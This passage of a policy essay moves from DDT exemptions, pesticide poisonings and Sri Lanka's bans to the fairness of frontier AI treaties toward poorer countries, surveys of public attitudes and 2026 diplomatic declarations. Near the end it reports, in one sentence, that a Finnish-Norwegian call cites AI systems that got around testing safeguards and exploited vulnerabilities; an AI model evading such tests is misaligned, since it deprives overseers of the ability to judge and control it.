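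Somebody else could pay that difference. South Africa, which pays for all its own spraying, says it will switch as soon as it can afford to. It also gives a technical reason for keeping DDT. In a parliamentary reply on the monitoring site People's Assembly, the government says the country's main malaria mosquitoes are highly resistant to pyrethroids, and that using different insecticides in different places helps slow resistance.

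Poorer countries have defended the exemption against deadlines. Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigns for DDT, reported that at the treaty's fifth conference, in 2011, African governments and India rejected an EU-backed timeline for ending its use. In 2025 many African delegates again said they couldn't phase it out that year. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the conference agreed that DDT was still justified "only in a few specific settings" and agreed to review the question at its next meeting. Countries have until 30 June 2026 to report their DDT use in 2024 and 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires*.

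### Why farmers spray dangerous products

Farmers usually have ordinary reasons for buying highly hazardous pesticides. Many older products are cheap because their patents have run out, and a farmer who can't tell which insect is eating the crop can buy one bottle that kills most of them. The shopkeeper may also be the farmer's lender and only source of advice.

If a family expects $400 from its cotton and has a one-in-five chance of losing the whole crop to insects, a $20 bottle of pesticide that removes this danger prevents an average loss of $80. A safer product at $50 would also be worth buying, but the family may not have $50 in the growing season, and the shop may offer credit only on the cheaper bottle. If the family has borrowed against its land, it could lose the farm after one failed harvest.

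Protective clothing is expensive too, and uncomfortable in the heat. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites an international code of conduct under which small farmers and farmworkers in hot climates should avoid any pesticide whose protective gear is uncomfortable, expensive or hard to get.

In *Risk preferences and pesticide use by cotton farmers in China*, Liu and Huang (2013) combined a survey with an experiment on farmers' attitudes to risk and found that more risk-averse farmers used more pesticide. Spraying works like insurance on the harvest, so a farmer who worries about a bad year sprays more. These farmers were growing insect-resistant cotton, which should have needed much less spraying.

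Farmers who gave more weight to losses used less pesticide, which Liu and Huang attribute to the farmers' fear of losing their health. A farmer may spray heavily because he is very cautious about money, or lightly because he is very cautious about illness, so the amount of pesticide he uses doesn't reveal how much danger he is willing to accept overall.

The finding may not hold for all farmers. *Farmers' risk preferences and pesticide use decisions* (Gong, Baylis and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier Chinese studies mostly covered commercial cotton growers, who are better off than farmers who eat most of what they grow. *The influence of risk preferences, knowledge, land consolidation, and landscape diversification* (Hou, Liu and colleagues) found that attitudes to losses and to unknown odds were more likely to affect pesticide use than attitudes to risk. Farmers' knowledge of pest control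 also made a significant difference, which suggests that some would have sprayed less if they had known more.

### How many people pesticides poison

In 2020 Wolfgang Boedeker and three colleagues at the Pesticide Action Network estimated that pesticides cause 385 million accidental poisonings and about 11,000 deaths a year. A *Letter to the editor* (Dunn, Reed and Neumann, 2021) argued that the total was too high and that a complete assessment should include the benefits of pesticides, such as protection from malaria and crop loss. The journal withdrew the paper in October 2024. Its *Retraction Note* (2024) explains that the researchers had treated some survey answers as yearly figures when the surveys had asked whether people had ever been poisoned. All four authors disagreed with the decision.

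They published an update elsewhere in September 2026, estimating 402 to 433 million poisonings a year and again about 11,000 deaths. The upper figure is equivalent to 46% of the world's 934 million farmers and farmworkers. They also tested the journal's objection and answered it fairly well. Leaving out the four countries with only lifetime figures lowered the estimate by about 2 million, and also leaving out countries whose surveys gave no time period lowered it by another 8 million.

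A bigger problem is deciding what counts as a poisoning. Most of the surveys asked farmers about their own symptoms, which could include a headache or nausea, and the results depended heavily on how researchers did this:

| Type of survey | Number of surveys | Average share of people poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Required at least two symptoms | 7 | 20% |
| Required at least one symptom | 21 | 50% |
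| 132 people or fewer | 48 | 60% |
| More than 332 people | 46 | 36% |

Headaches have many causes, including a day's work in the sun. Boedeker and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which farmers reported many symptoms whether they had sprayed a real insecticide or a placebo made from neem. If the 20% rate from the seven strictest surveys applied everywhere, there would be about 190 million poisonings a year. Seven surveys are too few to establish that figure, but the true number could easily be less than half the headline estimate and still be very large.

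The estimate of deaths depends heavily on India, whose government reported 7,805 accidental pesticide deaths in 2021, but it doesn't depend on these symptoms. Many countries have poor death records, so the real total may be higher. Boedeker and colleagues also cite an estimate that 110,000 to 168,000 people a year died by suicide using pesticides between 2010 and 2014, at least ten times the estimated number of accidental deaths. The government of one poor country has greatly reduced these suicides.

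### What Sri Lanka's bans cost

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, at about 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticides accounted for most of the deaths. That year the government banned the last insecticides in WHO's most toxic class. Another dangerous product, endosulfan, replaced them, so the government banned it too in 1998. By 2005 the suicide rate had fallen to 24, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of the country's policy on self-poisoning. The hospitals that researchers followed received as many patients with pesticide poisoning as before, but fewer of them died.

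Pesticide makers and some agronomists had warned that bans like these could reduce harvests or raise food prices. Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, compared Sri Lanka's yields with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh from 1980 to 2005, and looked more closely at rice and 13 vegetables. Yields varied from year to year but did not drop when the bans began. The cost of growing rice rose about 2.5-fold between 1990 and 2003, in line with the fall in the currency, and did not jump after either ban.

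The two insecticides that Sri Lanka banned in 1995 had made up 60% to 75% of imports of their chemical family. Farmers coped because the Ministry of Agriculture had made sure each crop had an affordable substitute. Manuweera worked in the office that registers the country's pesticides, so he had some interest in a favourable result. The study also couldn't have detected a small loss, but a large one would have shown up in the national figures.

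Between 2008 and 2011 the government phased out three more products, including the weedkiller paraquat. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* found that pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015. Suicides by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so most people did not switch to another method. In 2015 there were about 940 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from earlier trends. However, *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* found that two insecticides still on sale accounted for 56% of the pesticide suicides it recorded between 2011 and 2016, up from 7% in an earlier study.

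Sri Lanka is also the best-known example of a ban that went wrong. In the spring of 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government stopped imports of chemical fertiliser and pesticides almost overnight, partly to save foreign currency. Farmers had far too little organic fertiliser to replace the chemical fertiliser. The government withdrew most of the ban that November, but the 2022 rice harvest was about a third smaller than the previous year's.

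Fuel shortages and a collapsing economy also hurt that harvest, and the loss of fertiliser probably did more damage than the loss of pesticides. Manuweera and colleagues had noted that rice yields in Sri Lanka depend mainly on water, soil nutrients and the variety of rice. The 1990s are still a useful comparison, because the governments of that period removed a few of the deadliest products and checked that farmers had alternatives, while Rajapaksa's removed nearly everything at once.

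### Banned in Europe and sold abroad

When a rich country bans a pesticide, its companies can often still make it for export. In 2024, EU companies gave notice of plans to export 122,000 tonnes of pesticides that the EU doesn't allow on its own farms, according to Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025), an investigation with the Swiss campaign group Public Eye. That was 50% more than in 2018, mainly because the EU had banned dozens more chemicals since then. About 58% of the weight was bound for low- and middle-income countries. These figures are the companies' own estimates. They usually cover whole mixtures, not just the banned ingredient, and some companies ship less than they announce.

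The manufacturers argue that a European ban doesn't prove a product is unsafe elsewhere, and they have a point. The United States, Canada and Japan still allow many of these chemicals. The EU banned outdoor use of one, thiamethoxam, to protect bees, and another country might reasonably weigh bees against crops differently. Syngenta, which makes thiamethoxam, told Unearthed that each country should decide for itself.

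That argument is weaker for cyanamide, which makes grapevines bud earlier. The EU banned its use on farms in 2008 because it endangers people, particularly those who spray it. The German company Alzchem still exports it to countries including South Africa. Alzchem says that its distributors train users and that it supplies free protective equipment. A vineyard worker told Unearthed that she had sprayed cyanamide for four years without any training. She got overalls, gloves and a mask, but still developed a rash, and the skin on her face peeled. Farmworkers in South Africa often live on the farm, so a woman who refuses to spray could lose her home as well as her job.

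Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 to try to deal with this trade. Its main rule is prior informed consent. For each chemical on the treaty's list, every member government says whether it will accept imports, and exporting governments must make their companies respect that decision. If a country exports a chemical that it has banned at home but that isn't on the list, it must notify the importing government before the first shipment each year, so the importing government at least knows that the chemical is coming and that the exporting country has banned it.

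Listing a chemical doesn't ban it, yet a few governments can keep one off the list because members normally decide by consensus. The members agree that paraquat, for example, meets every criterion for listing, but they had still not listed it after their 2025 meeting, more than a decade after Sri Lanka banned it. In 2023 some members proposed a second list for blocked chemicals, which would have bound only the countries that ratified it. The proposal fell just short of the three-quarters majority it needed.

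Governments can also win many more exemptions than experts advise. At the same meetings in 2025, members of the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the EU had banned over evidence that it harms children's brains. Many governments asked for exemptions, citing food security and a lack of proven alternatives. The Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) counts 22 exempted uses, although the treaty's scientific committee had recommended only seven. Some of these governments may have needed the extra time, but nobody had checked their claims as carefully as the treaty's experts check claims about DDT.

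France and Belgium have gone further than prior informed consent and banned many of these exports. Companies can get round a national ban by shipping from another EU country. The European Commission promised in 2020 to end the production of such chemicals for export, but had not proposed a law by September 2025.

### Who knowingly accepted the risk

Heavy pesticide use in poorer countries is weak evidence that people there accept the danger. The vineyard worker had no training and little freedom to refuse, and her employer got the earlier grapes. A farmer who owns his land has more choice, but he may not know the odds of poisoning or have the money for a safer product. When Sri Lankan farmers had to switch to less deadly insecticides at similar prices, their yields didn't measurably fall, so they had apparently been getting almost nothing in return for the extra danger.

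The governments that kept DDT are a much better precedent for Arora's argument. They knew the evidence against it, gave their reasons on a public register and defended them every few years. They accepted a known hazard because malaria was killing their people and the alternatives cost more or didn't work. If rich countries had insisted on a complete ban in 2000, they would have applied their own idea of caution to people who had much more to lose from it.

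But these governments don't seem to have been more tolerant of risk than richer ones. The United States no longer had malaria when it banned DDT on cotton, but it made much the same judgment and exempted health uses. Madagascar and Yemen allowed DDT against malaria while banning it on farms, where the benefit was smaller. In the break-even sum, the gain *B* was larger in countries with malaria, which is enough to explain the difference.

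Even with DDT, the people who lived with the risk had not always chosen it. According to Botswana's entry in the register, residents complained about the stains DDT left on their walls. In Uganda, a court stopped the spraying in 2008 after a single season in two districts, and the government never resumed it, even after the order was lifted. The treaties don't settle the moral question of whether a government's consent is enough for its citizens.

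DDT also had a long record by 2000, which frontier AI doesn't have. A health ministry could count malaria cases each season, compare districts and stop spraying if the insecticide no longer worked. Some of the pollution crossed borders, and at the Johannesburg talks indigenous people from the Canadian Arctic described themselves as the world's early warning of it. But levels of DDT in air and in human milk or blood fell between 2000 and 2019 as countries used less. A government that wrongly accepted a risk from frontier AI might have no chance to reduce exposure afterwards.

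## Judging whether a frontier AI agreement is legitimate

Governments that kept using DDT had to report their use to other governments and justify it every few years. Frontier AI has no such arrangement. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the systems, and people in Malawi bear part of the risk although nobody asked them or their government. An agreement to restrict frontier AI could have the opposite fault if a few powerful countries wrote it and forced everyone else to comply.

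### Consent, procedure and results

An agreement is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred something else. They may have such a reason because they or their government consented, because a fair procedure gave them a real chance to shape the decision, or because each party could reasonably accept the results. One of these can partly make up for the lack of another. For example, someone who loses a fair trial never agreed to the verdict, but the fairness of the trial is still a reason to comply.

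*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a frontier AI project legitimate if people widely accept the process as fair and the project spreads its benefits broadly. It adds that the changes such a project brings are so large that they may require democratic consent.

International law relies mostly on consent, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. This protects outsiders less than it seems to, because a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to the countries that had agreed to run the risk, and treaty members can put heavy pressure on non-members by refusing to sell them chips.

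Poorer countries currently fare worst on procedure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count of participation in seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Of the UN's 193 members, seven took part in all of them and 118, mainly in the Global South, took part in none. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) warns that these countries may have to adopt standards they had little power to shape.

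Including more people from poorer countries would help only a little if others set the agenda. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, calls this the "paradox of participation", in which an organisation includes these people without shifting the power to decide.

### Who should have a say

Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin defends this principle by arguing that people vote with their neighbours because neighbours usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, and on more matters than strangers do. In a closed country such as Japan before the 1850s, hardly anyone outside had a stake in what the government did. Once decisions affect people far away, distance is no longer a good reason to leave them out.

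Goodin also discusses a narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. Even this rule includes many foreigners, because states claim the right to punish people abroad for crimes such as counterfeiting their currency.

The two principles have the same implications for restricting frontier AI but different ones for building it. A treaty that banned large training runs everywhere would bind Kenyans, so Kenya should have a say in it under both principles. A training run in California does not bind Kenyans, so under the all-subjected principle Kenya gets no say, even if the resulting system could kill people in Nairobi. The all-affected principle seems clearly better for this case.

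Critics say the all-affected principle is unworkable because nearly every decision affects someone far away. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* replies that the principle settles who is entitled to be included and leaves the design of institutions for later. A harder question is how much say each person should get. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it isn't obvious that everyone should get an equal say. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter.

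That weighting would come close to one vote per person on a danger that could kill everyone, so India would have over 200 times as many votes as Denmark. It would give extra weight to sick people without treatment when the issue is harm from delay, and many of them live in poorer countries. No international body votes this way, but a council of two governments is very far from this standard.

### When one person may endanger another

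Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. He then tries five rules for when other considerations can override that right.

1. The total benefit outweighs the risk. This would let a factory poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained enough.
2. The person at risk gets a benefit that outweighs it. This would forbid nearly all driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's trip.
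3. As in rule 2, or many people share the same risk and each gains from the arrangement. This permits driving, but not exchanges of different risks, such as living near one factory while buying the products of another.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. This permits such exchanges, but it would also permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off for it.
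5. The system must also be equitable, so that the person gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson tentatively accepts the fifth rule. Under it, a company that wants to build frontier AI would have to justify the risk to a particular woman in Malawi, and pointing to the world's total gain wouldn't be enough. If Danes got new medicines 20 years before she did, the company would probably fail that test.

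The rule is less demanding of countries that restrict AI. A government that stops its own companies from building a dangerous system exposes nobody to a new risk, although it leaves people with diseases that the system might have cured. Many utilitarians would reject this distinction, because they consider a death from delay as bad as a death from catastrophe. But even on Hansson's view, a country needs a stronger justification for stopping others from building or buying a system, because it is then interfering with their efforts to help themselves.

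Hansson also gives a reason to be careful with the limits in the earlier calculations, which compared average outcomes. Averages are a good guide to seat-belt laws because luck evens out over thousands of accidents. He notes that this can't happen with a nuclear war, and the same is true of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

### What contractualists would say

Contractualists hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to each affected person individually, so small gains to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. *Contractualism and social risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) extends this to risk by judging each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, called the ex ante approach.

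*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the ex ante approach with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first. Frick would choose the second, because doctors could honestly tell each child that it was the better bet. The rival ex post approach is based on how things will turn out, and it supports the first vaccine because some child is almost certain to die if the second is used.

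Frick's choice is attractive because it is a good bet for everyone, and frontier AI may not be. In the earlier illustration, AI doubles consumption in the richer country and raises it by 20% in the poorer one, with γ = 1. If the danger is 8%, expected well-being rises from 6 to 6.16 in the richer country and falls from 4.39 to 4.21 in the poorer one. The 0.18 that the poorer person loses if companies build the AI is more than the 0.16 that the richer person forgoes if they don't. On these figures the poorer person has the stronger complaint, so under the ex ante approach, companies should not build the AI.

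A dying patient could reverse that answer. If AI has a 12% chance of curing her in time and giving her 40 more years, she gains 4.8 years on average. A healthy young man with 50 years left loses 4 years on average from an 8% risk of death. Her claim is stronger than his, and a strict contractualist can't add up the complaints of billions of people like him. Most people would find it hard to accept that one patient's chance of a cure could justify endangering everyone.

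The ex post approach has trouble here too. It rejects the risky vaccine because some child is almost sure to die, but frontier AI would probably kill either nearly everyone or no one. So it is far from certain that building frontier AI will kill anyone, but almost certain that someone will die waiting for a cure.

Rüger objects mainly to the ex ante approach. A third vaccine is sure to fail 1,000 particular children, and Frick's theory forbids it if doctors know who they are. If the doctors lose the test results, the theory permits the same vaccine, because every child's prospects now look good. Under such a theory, an AI developer could find its plans easier to justify if it avoided finding out who would be left without the benefits of AI.

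Hansson's fifth rule is vaguer than either version of contractualism, but it seems the better guide to frontier risk. The principles apply to the two acts as follows:

| Principle | Building without poorer countries' consent | Restricting without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected | They should have a say | They should have a say |
| All-subjected | They have no claim to a say | They should have a say if the rules bind them |
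| Hansson's fifth rule | Wrong unless they get a fair share of the gains | Easier to justify, unless it blocks their own efforts |
| Ex ante contractualism | Wrong if it is a bad bet for the person with the strongest complaint | Wrong if someone has a stronger claim to the benefits |

Requiring every country's actual consent wouldn't work for either building frontier AI or restricting it. Hansson notes that if everyone could veto every risk, people would block each other's cars and heating. With frontier AI, the most cautious country could stop everyone from building it, and the least cautious could block any restriction.

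### Arguments for deferring to poorer countries

If good surveys one day showed that people in poorer countries would accept more risk from frontier AI than people in rich ones, there would be two arguments for giving that preference extra weight.

Delaying AI means more deaths in poorer countries, where people die of things that better technology could prevent. Those who can safely wait mostly live elsewhere. This is a serious argument against a long halt, and against any agreement that also restricts ordinary medical or teaching tools. It is a weaker argument against a short delay to the most dangerous systems, because clinics and existing AI could already prevent many of these deaths.

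Richer countries could also compensate for some of the harm the delay causes, for example by funding clinics, but nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. Frick's ex ante theory is little help with questions of compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante approach can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated at all.

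A frontier AI agreement can override the views of people in poorer countries without being paternalist. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good, such as banning a homework chatbot in Kenya because Kenyan parents supposedly can't judge its mistakes. Stopping a company, Kenyan or American, from building a system that could kill people in Peru is not paternalist, because it protects people who didn't make the choice. It would still be paternalist for rich countries to dismiss Kenyan objections to the agreement as ignorance, or for a company to build frontier AI on the grounds that poor people need it, without asking them.

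### Arguments against deferring

An AI catastrophe would fall on everyone, so a country may accept the danger for itself but not on behalf of its neighbours. The same is true of caution. If Denmark may not accept a risk on Malawi's behalf, it is hard to see why it may turn down a cure on Malawi's behalf. Countries therefore need to decide together how much risk to accept, rather than leaving the decision to the boldest or the most cautious.

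Much of the gain from frontier AI could go to the companies that own it rather than to poorer countries. Supporters of faster development can rightly reply that this is an argument for sharing the gains, but a promise to share them isn't enough. Poorer countries' willingness to take a risk in exchange for benefits doesn't count as support for an agreement until someone is obliged to deliver those benefits.

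*Need can distort what people say they want.* The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who live with deprivation often adjust their wishes to it, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, but only about 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of widowers. Nussbaum describes undernourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and apparently didn't regard this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to.

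People who are used to dangerous roads and unsafe water might worry less about one more danger. But people can also get used to poor services, so a parent who has never seen a good clinic may ask too little of AI.

Outsiders could use the theory of adaptive preferences to dismiss any answer they dislike. Comfortable people also adapt to their circumstances, and may underrate how much a delay would harm others. A hungry family that accepts food it suspects is unsafe may have bad options rather than distorted preferences. Sen and Nussbaum mostly use the idea to argue for giving people more options, which suggests a test. Interviewers could describe the danger and a realistic alternative, such as a funded clinic now and frontier AI later, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, it deserves full weight.

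*Willingness to pay reflects poverty as well as values.* By Viscusi and Masterman's averages, the value of a statistical life is about 60 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. A planner who added up dollars would therefore count one death in a high-income country as equal to about 60 deaths in low-income countries.

In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing on similar grounds that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poorer countries. He later said he had meant it ironically, but the conclusion follows from the method.

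Economists can fairly reply that a poorer government has good reason to use these local values when it spends its own budget. If Malawi's health ministry spent as much per life saved on road safety as Denmark does, it would have nothing left for vaccines. But the values shouldn't be used to decide how much danger foreigners may impose on a poorer country's people.

Together, these arguments support giving poorer countries a real share in the decision and giving extra weight to their need for benefits. They don't support inferring from surveys, or from people's spending on safety, that those countries accept a higher risk, and then treating that inference as permission.

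### What the public would accept

People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. In a 47-country online survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of people said AI needs regulation, and only 43% said their country's existing rules are sufficient. Clear majorities in every country supported international law on AI. People in emerging economies were more likely to consider current safeguards adequate, so they may feel less urgency about new ones.

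Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries about what they want from AI rules. Four of the countries are poorer (Brazil, China, India and South Africa), but none is low-income, and the survey used an online panel. Agreement that AI requires regulation was lowest in India and South Africa, but still well above the midpoint of the scale.

Respondents choosing between pairs of hypothetical rules picked rules meant to protect people's safety about 12 percentage points more often than rules meant to promote innovation. This difference was roughly four times the effect of having governments rather than companies write the rules, or of regulating internationally rather than nationally.

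People in Brazil, India and South Africa, three poorer countries with less control over frontier AI, preferred international rules to national ones, as did Germans and Britons. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese and American publics, whose acceptance a treaty on frontier AI most needs, are therefore the least keen on one.

A survey for Google found an apparent preference for innovation. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation, and 58% chose science. Among the 19 countries whose answers Stanford HAI charts, support for science was 71% in Nigeria, 66% in Mexico and 62% in Brazil, but 47% in South Africa and 46% in India.

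The five poorer countries and the 14 richer ones both average 58%. The question also contrasts medical progress with protecting *industries*, so someone who wants strict rules against engineered pandemics could easily choose science.

Trust in foreign regulators differs much more. Poushter and colleagues report that a median of 53% across 25 countries trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Averaging the richer and poorer countries separately, with equal weight for each country, produces a different picture:

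| Trusted to regulate AI | 16 high-income countries | 9 poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 45% |
| United States | 39% | 47% |
| China | 22% | 48% |

The EU's lead in trust comes entirely from the richer countries. In the poorer ones, the EU, the US and China are trusted about equally, but levels of trust vary a lot between countries. Majorities in Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia trust all three, while in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, fewer than 40% trust any of them. Nigerians might therefore welcome a treaty that the US and China wrote together, and Mexicans might be hostile to it.

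These answers also depend on what people think of each power in general. In Turkey, for example, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. People may also trust a foreign government to regulate AI well without agreeing to obey its rules.

### Who speaks for a country

The governments that sign treaties often want something different from the people they represent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 63% of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg describe American policy as centred on innovation and market-led governance, and say that, of the major approaches, it fits public preferences worst, even among Americans.

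Negotiators may also be less cautious about AI than the people they represent. In the same survey, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than everyone else did, and most diplomats and technology ministers belong to that group. This is also some evidence against the idea that caution is a luxury, since the most privileged respondents were less cautious than the rest.

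Only a government can commit a country to inspections or close a data centre, so an agreement needs governments' consent. How well that consent represents citizens depends on whether they could have objected. A vote in an elected parliament after open debate is fairly good evidence that it represents them, and much better evidence than a signature from a government that jails its critics. The agreement may still protect people living under such a government.

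If a government wants to accept more risk from frontier AI than its citizens do, it is risking their lives against their wishes, and other countries shouldn't treat its consent as its citizens' consent. A government that is more cautious than its public, as Zambia's may have been in 2002, at least isn't adding to the danger for others, but it should have to show what it will do for the people who lose by waiting. Where nobody knows what the public thinks, negotiators should find out with a representative survey that gives respondents the odds.

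### A checklist, applied to a treaty between the great powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also ban groups of more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The halt could last for decades.

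Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could later add other powerful states. The draft aims for worldwide membership and would encourage other countries to join with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions if necessary. Suppose the United States, China and their allies wrote and adopted a treaty like this without involving other countries.

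| Question | Answer for this treaty |
|---|---|
| Did the countries it affects have a say before the text was final? | No. Most poorer countries would see it only once it was finished. |
| Can they change it later? | Hardly. The council would keep membership small so that it could act quickly. |
| Does it reduce a danger that others had imposed on them? | Yes, if it works. This is its best claim to legitimacy. |
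| Do they keep the AI they already use? | Mostly. It preserves current applications but gives up future benefits, as Scher and colleagues admit. |
| Do they get a fair share of the gains and help with the costs? | Uncertain. It offers benefits for joining, but these could depend on the council's goodwill. |
| Can they help to decide when the limits end? | No. A two-country council could keep the halt too long or end it too early. |
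| Did governments check what their own people would accept? | Nothing would require it. |

Scher and colleagues keep the council small because more members would slow its response to a technology that changes every month, and because the treaty would achieve little without both the United States and China. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), however, argues that the strongest case for including more countries is effectiveness, because dangerous actors can move to wherever the rules don't apply. A country that helped to write the rules is also more likely to report a hidden data centre.

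Under the treaty, the United States and China could legitimately stop their own companies without asking Malawi, since this would reduce a danger that Malawi never accepted. Punishing Malawi for buying chips is harder to justify, because it would make Malawians obey a rule they had no part in writing. In an emergency, a short ban on sales of the most dangerous equipment might still be justified. Decades of sanctions under a two-country council would not be justified unless the countries subject to them gained a vote on the rules and a fair share of what the rules protect.

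## Writing terms that richer and poorer countries can both accept

Governments of poorer countries mostly use their declarations on AI to ask for computing power, money, skills and a say in the rules. They rarely ask for permission to take more risk with frontier AI. A drafter who read these declarations as opposition to safety rules would misjudge what would get those governments to sign.

### What the governments have asked for

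Ministers and officials from across Africa met in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025 for the Global AI Summit on Africa. The summit's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 countries as signatories. They promised a $60 billion AI fund made up of public, private and charitable money. They also promised "sovereign" computing power, meaning data centres that African countries control, and backed an African scientific panel to study AI's risks and opportunities. In the declaration, they neither called for nor opposed limits on the most capable models.

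Eighty-seven countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which India hosted in New Delhi that February. The declaration is mainly about spreading AI and making it affordable. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". Because rich countries also endorsed it, the declaration is better evidence of what everyone will sign when nothing is binding than of what poorer countries want.

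The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, is a better guide. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026), speaking jointly with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for lasting, funded help with training and institutions, along with technology transfer and "policy space", the freedom for countries to choose their own policies. It accepted that transparency, human oversight and safeguards are essential, but wanted concrete support so that every country can apply them. It also said the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI confirmed its complaint that a few places have most of the computing power, data and expertise.

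China's part in the statement makes it harder to interpret. China builds frontier models, so "policy space" would suit its AI companies as well as Malawi's ministries.

Some of the requests are cheap. In April, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support so that delegates from developing countries could attend the Dialogue. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

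Poorer countries disagree among themselves about restricting AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from that September. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Yet less than a year earlier, India's prime minister had asked the G20, a group of large economies, for a global compact with human oversight and "safety-by-design" (Outlook India, *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*).

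Pakistan's foreign minister said his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". I think this is the most useful sentence in the collection for a drafter, because in it he identifies what would make a government that is open to limits refuse them.

Much of this comes from a worry that people who could benefit from AI will never get it, perhaps because a clinic has no reliable power for its screening software, or because a company won't sell in a country with unclear rules. Some officials call this "missed use", as distinct from misuse, which is using AI to do harm. A health minister in a poor country can see missed use every day, while an engineered pandemic is still hypothetical.

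Abungu and colleagues argue that poorer countries have their own reasons to care about highly capable AI, because the harm would be worst where institutions are weakest. A World Bank count cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) supports this. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with emergencies such as cyberattacks. Low-income countries have six, and since there are about 25 such countries, most have none. Poorer countries could lose out by not using AI, which is a good reason to leave everyday AI out of an agreement, but countries with weak defences should want the agreement more than most.

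### Where the talks stood in December 2026

By early December, governments had not agreed on any binding global limits on frontier AI. The agreement with the most powerful backers was also the least restrictive. On 2 September, the G20, chaired by the United States, issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. Even China and Russia supported it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

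Finland and Norway took a different approach later that month. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Its main demands, as listed in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), are compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reports, and perhaps a new international institution. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call. Most signatories were European, so it was still largely an initiative of rich countries.

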